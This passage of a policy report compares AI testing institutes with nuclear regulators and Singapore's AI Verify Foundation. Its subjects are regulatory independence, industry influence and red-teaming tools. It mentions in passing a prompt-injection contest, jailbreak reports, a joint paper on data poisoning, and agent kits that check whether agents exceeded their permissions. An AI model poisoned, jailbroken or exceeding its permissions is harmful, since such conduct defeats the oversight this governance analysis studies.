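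Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave the work of developing nuclear power to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license and inspect reactors. In Britain, DSIT had a similar double role until July 2026, courting AI companies while housing AISI.

When the Atomic Energy Commission was split up, its laboratories mostly stayed with the side that developed reactors. If the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had depended on those laboratories or on reactor operators for every experiment, it would have judged reactors on evidence from people who wanted them to succeed. Congress therefore required the NRC to have its own research office. In 2021 that office had funding for 197 full-time staff, plus about $41.5 million, according to RadWaste Monitor.

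A regulator that has its own research may still not act on it. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required regular drills and emergency equipment able to withstand floods and earthquakes as severe as the latest estimates. The commissioners removed both requirements in 2019, and the majority argued that the requirements failed the agency's cost-benefit test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Some members of Congress objected.

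### Sharing data and drawing conclusions separately

By the late 1990s the NRC's research budget was shrinking. In *Plan for Increased Cooperative Research with Industry and Other Federal Agencies*, Callan (1997), the NRC's senior manager, told the commissioners that the agency was paying about $7 million a year towards joint programmes that cost more than $50 million in total. In one of them, researchers melted two tons of reactor material to find out whether water poured on top could cool it. The NRC shared the cost with the Department of Energy, ten foreign and international organisations and the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the electricity industry. Each contributed about $1 million. Callan thought it unlikely that any of them would have run the tests alone.

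The NRC and EPRI signed a general research agreement that year. The 2021 version, their *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers fire, ageing materials, advanced reactors, AI and other subjects. The two organisations may run experiments together and check that the data are sound. They may not jointly interpret the results or draw joint conclusions about what they mean for regulation. Under the agreement, EPRI can't advise the NRC, and it needs written permission to suggest that the NRC endorses a joint study. Nothing NRC staff say or do in a joint project binds the agency when it makes rules or licenses a reactor.

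Under these limits, if the NRC and EPRI heat 40 cables and 12 fail, they can publish the temperatures and failures together. The NRC then decides on its own whether the failures call for a new rule, and EPRI decides what to tell the electricity companies. If they disagree, the public can see that they are drawing different conclusions from the same data.

The arrangement still gives the industry some influence. Both sides must agree to a project, so EPRI can block a joint study of a subject it dislikes, though the NRC can study the subject alone. Neither side may publish unreleased data early without written approval from senior managers on both sides. The 1997 draft let each side publish when it judged appropriate. Meetings are generally closed to the public if they cover company secrets or unverified findings.

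EPRI also lends the NRC, free of charge, a program that simulates severe accidents. Nine named NRC employees may use it to check electricity companies' submissions and to compare its results with those of MELCOR, the NRC's own program. A regulator that had only the industry's program could miss the same errors as the companies.

The 2021 agreement ran until 30 September 2026, and neither side appears to have announced a renewal by early December.

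### A joint method for estimating fire risk

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to material around the electrical cables. The fire knocked out several safety systems. The NRC responded with detailed rules, which Lochbaum (2014) describes in *Fire When NOT Ready*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. For example, operators had to keep the cables for main and backup safety systems at least 20 feet apart or enclose one set in fire-resistant material.

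Such rules are easy to check, but they apply in much the same way to a room full of combustible material as to an empty one. In 2004 the NRC began letting operators use estimates of their plants' fire risk instead. That required a method that both the industry and the NRC could trust, and the NRC had already raised technical objections to EPRI's earlier methods.

An analyst estimates the risk from one possible fire by multiplying how often it starts by the chances that it is severe, that nobody puts it out in time, and that it then damages the reactor core. If an electrical cabinet catches fire once in 1,000 years, one such fire in ten is severe, staff fail to put out one severe fire in five in time, and one in 100 of the fires they fail to put out damages the core, the estimated risk is one case of core damage in 5 million years.

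0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0000002 a year

That is once in 5 million years. The analyst does the same for every important fire in the plant and adds up the results. If the method treated four cabinet fires in ten as severe, the risk from this cabinet would be four times as high. An industry could therefore make its plants look much safer by arguing for a lower value of this one number, and a cautious regulator could do the reverse.

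The NRC's research office and EPRI each appointed a team, with its own programme manager and experts in fires, plant systems, electrical circuits and human error. Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory, led the NRC's team, and the contractor SAIC led EPRI's. Each expert wrote the instructions for one part of the method with a counterpart from the other team. Two nuclear plants helped the teams test the instructions, and staff from other operators reviewed the drafts.

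If two counterparts couldn't agree, the programme managers led a further discussion, and then the project managers did. If that also failed, the teams would publish both positions, but they reached agreement on every issue. In September 2005, after releasing a draft for public comment, NRC and EPRI published *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities*, usually known by its NRC number, NUREG/CR-6850.

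Complete agreement may mean that the teams settled every question on the evidence, or that one side gave way to avoid a public disagreement. The project's own reviewers came from companies that operate reactors, so none of them had a reason to object that a number was too generous to the industry.

The NRC's independent advisers also reviewed the method. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Final NUREG/CR-6850* (2005) recommended publication but noted that neither trial plant had finished a complete fire study with the method, which it called a missed opportunity. It also called for more work on uncertainties that the method left unquantified.

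The method goes further than the data sharing proposed in the 1997 draft agreement, because choosing how to treat a severe fire involves judgement. But the NRC kept its legal decision separate. The method imposes no regulatory requirements, and the research office's participation didn't imply approval of any plant's study. The NRC issued its own guide to the new rules, and its licensing staff then reviewed each plant's application.

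The first two plants applied in 2008 and got approval in 2010. Altogether 46 reactors committed to the new rules, and 43 had their amended licences by May 2019, according to the NRC.

Operators soon complained that the method overstated the danger of fires. Pietrangelo (2009), of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, wrote to the NRC's chairman to ask for more realistic estimates and proposed better data, refined methods and more fire tests. The NRC and EPRI published a joint supplement the following year.

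The industry's complaint that the results were too high is mild evidence that the NRC's team didn't simply defer to it, since the industry would have had less reason to complain about a method it had written to suit itself. But the industry could also have been bargaining for an even easier method, and the NRC couldn't say with confidence how far the estimates exceeded the real risk.

### Operators' fees and the NRC's independence since 2025

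Federal law requires the NRC to recover almost its whole budget from the companies it regulates. Operators pay around $5 million a year for each operating reactor, and companies pay by the hour when the NRC reviews their applications. Operators can't avoid the fees by refusing inspection. The money goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides how much the NRC can spend. The fees are therefore more like a levy than like payments for AI testing that could make an institute want to please its customers.

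Electricity companies also pay for EPRI. Their customers thus ended up paying for most of both teams in the fire project.

Fees give the industry a reason to lobby Congress about the NRC's size and speed. A 2024 law reduced fees for some applicants, told the NRC to make its reviews more efficient, and required it to add licensing efficiency to its mission statement. In May 2025 President Trump ordered broader reform of the agency. His administration later dismissed a Democratic commissioner without cause and required the White House budget office to approve all new NRC rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics at a House hearing in January 2026 said this undermined the 1974 separation and alleged improper influence by the Department of Energy. Others praised the administration for removing obstacles to new reactors.

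In October 2025, the NRC and the Department of Energy also updated their agreement to share expertise and coordinate work on advanced reactors, according to Nuclear News' *NRC, DOE update MOU* (2025). The department is overseeing the safety of some new reactors itself, including one that the company Oklo plans in Idaho, so an agency that promotes nuclear power is again judging the safety of certain reactors.

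Cooperation with the Department of Energy may save the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) time when it later reviews a design similar to one the department has approved, and the department's laboratories know a great deal about unusual reactors. But the NRC could become reluctant to question a design that another part of the government has already approved.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop its requirement that operators keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and rely on specific dose limits instead. It expects the change to save money while keeping exposure within safe limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that workers and the public could receive higher doses. That month a House subcommittee also approved a bill that would require the independent advisers who reviewed the fire method to get the NRC's permission for certain safety reviews.

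The White House gained this influence without any change to the 1974 law. CAISI has even less protection, because no law specifically establishes it.

### What the AI institutes have and lack

Aviation and nuclear power use some of the same safeguards when regulators do research with companies. AISI and CAISI have parts of this arrangement.

| Safeguard | Aviation | Nuclear power | AISI and CAISI |
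|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power in reserve | FAA can ground aircraft and require repairs | NRC can refuse a licence or order a reactor to close | None |
| Data from many firms | ASIAS covers nearly all airline flights | EPRI collects records from many operators | Mainly a few public contests involving several developers |
| Separate conclusions | CAST agrees on fixes, and the FAA alone makes rules | NRC and EPRI interpret shared data separately | Joint papers usually contain joint conclusions |
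| Public reports | General results, without airlines' names | Joint research reports | Joint papers, but few complete reports on safeguard tests |

The biggest difference between the FAA and AISI is that AISI lacks legal power. The FAA can promise not to punish an airline for what its flight data reveal, and the promise is valuable because the FAA could otherwise impose a penalty. AISI can't make developers the same offer because it has no penalty to waive.

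The institutes could pool more data without a new law. Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, in which only AISI and CAISI received all the attack data, already resembles what MITRE does for airlines. A permanent version would also collect the attacks and near misses that developers find in their own products, and a non-profit could remove the names from these reports before anyone else saw them.

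Hiding the names of AI developers would be harder than hiding the names of airlines. With 46 airlines in the pool, a reader can't easily guess which one reported a bad landing. If only four developers reported jailbreaks, rivals could probably identify the source of a report from the style of the safeguard. The non-profit might have to combine several months of reports or describe only weaknesses it had seen at two or more companies.

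AISI could easily adopt the NRC's rule on separate conclusions. The joint paper on data poisoning, for example, made a bolder forecast about larger models than Anthropic's own account did. Under the NRC's rule, the partners would have published the results together and interpreted them separately, and readers would have seen that difference immediately.

The rule would be harder to apply to safeguard testing, because the company needs testers to explain why an attack worked. But the NRC's structure is a precedent for having different staff advise developers and assess them. Its research office runs the projects with EPRI, and other staff license the reactors.

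## Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and company membership

In Singapore, companies can join the AI Verify Foundation, which builds the country's AI tests, and some members vote on what it builds next. The FAA and the NRC, by contrast, do research with companies but make the rules alone.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates Singapore's technology and media industries, launched the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023. The foundation is a non-profit company, wholly owned by IMDA, that makes free tools for testing AI. According to the foundation's *What's next?*, it had 200 member organisations by the time of its 2025 testing pilot, fewer than NIST's consortium.

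### Who the members are and what they decide

An organisation can join as a general or premier member. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine premier members: Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro, Salesforce and IMDA itself. Resaro is the only one whose main business is testing AI. IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) names seven founders. One of them, Aicadium, an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek, is no longer among the premier members. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safeguards AISI and CAISI have tested most publicly, are not premier members.

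Under the AI Verify Foundation's *Membership Charter*, each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee, and these representatives elect a chair. The chair can appoint more people to the committee, but these appointees can't vote. General members have no vote either.

The committee aims for consensus. If it cannot reach one and votes at a meeting, two-thirds of the premier members' representatives must be present, and a majority decides. With nine premier members, a quorum is six, and as few as four votes can decide a question. The companies hold eight of the nine votes, so they could outvote IMDA on any question, and six of them could amend the charter against its wishes. IBM in effect has two votes because it owns Red Hat.

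IMDA still has the stronger position. The committee mostly gives "guidance", and under the charter, premier members have none of the rights that company law gives to members of a company like the foundation. The wording on the product roadmap could mean either that the committee sets its direction or that it only advises.

The charter mentions no fees. It leaves each side's obligations to individual membership agreements, and the foundation doesn't appear to have published what premier members pay. If their payments made up a large share of the foundation's income, premier members would have influence beyond what the voting rules give them.

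### The two testing tools

IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission released the first version of AI Verify in May 2022, a year before the foundation existed. They had consulted ten companies and partnerships, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which are now premier members of the foundation. AI Verify combines a written framework based on 11 principles, such as transparency and accountability, with software that tests a system's fairness, robustness and explainability. The software is for traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applicants. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the owner or an outside tester can run it.

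In May 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, a tool for testing applications built on large language models. Moonshot can red-team an application and run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One sample question is whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice and braised chicken. It is a Malay dish, so a chatbot that answers "true" may be unreliable about Singapore. The core benchmarks cover invented facts, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts.

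Members helped build Moonshot. H2O.ai, which sells AI software, contributed to it, according to *H2O.ai Collaborates With the AI Verify Foundation*. The foundation also credits seven partners and contributors, none of which is a consumer or patients' group. They include the telecoms company Singtel, the hospital group Thomson Medical and the government's technology agency.

The foundation releases its code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone, including companies that never joined, can use, change or sell it. AISI's Inspect is also free to everyone, but AISI hasn't given companies votes on the tool's future.

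### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation began a trial of paid expertise rather than free software. It involved 17 organisations that used or sold AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. Each application had one outside tester, except for two that had two. One testing firm, Ragas, advised without a partner. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the teams worked.

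| Organisation | Application | Tester | Part of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport | Chatbot for visitors | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Thousands of automated attacks, and simulated users with unusual questions |
| Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports with advice on follow-up | Softserve | Comparison with facts that a specialist had taken from the same reports |
| Checkmate | Scam and fact checker | Advai | Attacks designed around the hand-offs between steps of the system |
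| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Fairly | Comparison of outcomes by sex and race |
| Tookitaki | Assistant for money-laundering investigators | Resaro | 100 normal queries altered with missing data and planted errors |

Nine of the 17 applications were in full use, seven were in limited use and one was still in testing. Most organisations worried chiefly about inaccurate answers, followed by breaches of industry rules and unsafe content. For example, the hospital needed its tool to extract the right facts and recommend the right follow-up. Softserve checked each step separately. It compared the extracted facts with a specialist's, then ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline to find the correct recommendation. If only the second check failed, the tool had extracted the right facts but made the wrong recommendation.

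Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding suitable test data. Most of them used a language model to grade answers because people couldn't grade enough, but had people check samples of the grading. The report's other main advice was to choose tests for the particular use and to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output.

Many of the tests were small. They typically took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks and used a few hundred test cases. With 300 cases, a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of never appearing. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrote in the report that testers could catch a fault affecting one answer in 10,000 with 99.99 per cent confidence by trying about 10,000 prompts, but that many prompts would give them only a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. They would need about 92,000 to reach 99.99 per cent.

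IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. This may have made companies more willing to take part, but the government learned how testers work rather than how well the applications performed. AISI officials, by contrast, see the failures directly.

### The sandbox and accredited testers

IMDA and the foundation made the pilot permanent in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The foundation introduces companies to testers, but the company and tester agree terms between themselves. They then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, which the foundation publishes. IMDA charges nothing and is working towards paying part of the testers' fees. Regulators can observe, but a participant can keep them out.

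By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. That would make the sandbox slower than the pilot, which finished its 17 within a few months. The testing firm AIDX examined one of the 13, MangaChat, a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

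Participants in the pilot had asked for an accreditation scheme so that customers could tell which testers were competent. In October 2026 the foundation accredited its first five testers, all of them also listed as testers in the pilot: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation checks a firm's technical skill, finances, capacity and track record, and expects it to do business in Singapore. Accreditation covers only specific kinds of testing, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported, and doesn't guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe.

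### Singapore's AI Safety Institute

Singapore's counterpart to AISI is a separate body, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that the government appointed to the role in 2024. The institute tests AI models, while the sandbox is for testing the applications that companies build on them.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how the British, American and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on a Meta model with public weights. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore first measured a score of 89.9 per cent, compared with 96.4 for the American institute and 94.8 for the British. The institutes traced the difference to how their software read the model's answers and how much reasoning it allowed the model to write. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. This is a good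 argument for shared testing software, because competent teams using the same questions could otherwise reach different conclusions about the same model.

A later exercise by the international network covered AI agents and included some closed models. AISI wrote that the exercise's main purpose was to study testing methods rather than the models' results.

It isn't publicly known whether the institute tests premier members' unreleased models. The foundation's charter doesn't oblige members to submit them, and the institute doesn't appear to have published terms for such tests. Companies have made their agreements with other parts of the government. In June 2026, IMDA and Microsoft agreed to explore ways of testing the most capable models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October, on the day it opened its Singapore office, Anthropic signed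 a memorandum with the digital ministry that included technical exchanges to evaluate Anthropic's models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The memorandum also covers responsible adoption and incident response (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*), so it mixes evaluation with other aims, much as the British memoranda do.

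The foundation's work has some influence on the institute. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* adapts IMDA's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications that drew on the pilot. More than 60 companies commented on the guide before IMDA released its first full version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

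### Members and the yardstick

Singapore's arrangement spreads costs and benefits more widely than one in which a government team tests a single developer's safeguards. A small firm can download the same tools as Google, and companies that want a detailed test can pay for it themselves. But premier members such as Google, Microsoft and Salesforce help decide how the tools develop, and they sell the kinds of products the tools test.

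A member could benefit without falsifying anything. Suppose its product scores 95 on four kinds of risk and 50 on a fifth. The average is 86, but it would be 95 if the test left out the fifth risk. The member could argue in good faith that this risk is hard to measure and should wait for the next version of the test.

Testing applications rather than underlying models also suits some members. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM sell models to the companies that build applications. If a customer's chatbot invents facts because of a weakness in the model, the published case study is about the chatbot. The foundation has a sound reason for testing applications, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer errors than an office helpdesk, and an application can fail in ways that its model doesn't. There is no public evidence that members pushed for this approach.

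Members have also helped with guidance on AI agents, which several of them sell. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on its agent testing kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Testers use the kit to check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. These checks are sensible, and engineers who build agents know where agents go wrong. The government is also trying out members' products. *AI Agents*, by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes a four-month trial of AI agents with Google.

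The foundation doesn't appear to have answered the conflict-of-interest objection directly. It argues more generally for involving companies because AI testing is too immature for the foundation to develop alone, and its charter promises a "neutral platform". Each premier member has one vote, so the richest can't buy more, but this doesn't help if most premier members want the same thing.

Moonshot's open code is a better protection, because anyone can compare successive versions, see that a test was removed, and publish a stricter version. Outsiders can't do this with the safeguard tests that AISI and CAISI run privately. Even with Moonshot, they wouldn't learn why the foundation dropped a test unless the governing committee decided to disclose its proceedings, which are confidential by default.

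Resaro has a different conflict because it has a vote on the committee that guides the foundation, and the foundation accredits it. One of its executives, Miguel Fernandes, had called for formal accreditation in the pilot. The programme's published terms don't specify who decides on applications or whether a member must stay out of a decision about itself. The foundation could fix this with a simple rule. Resaro's presence may also do some good, because a testing firm gains from thorough testing while most other premier members would prefer cheap, quick tests, but it can't do much with one vote in nine.

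Nobody appears to have shown that a member weakened a test, or to have independently studied whether members influence the tools. A researcher could look for bias by running Moonshot and a separately designed set of tests on products from members and non-members. If members' products did much better than others on Moonshot but not on the separate tests, the foundation would need to explain the difference.

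The question will matter more if the tools become an international standard. In April 2026 Singapore was promoting ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the proposal as building on the AI Verify toolkit, the Starter Kit and the sandbox. National standards bodies vote on such drafts, so countries with no ties to the foundation could still object to a test that favours its members.
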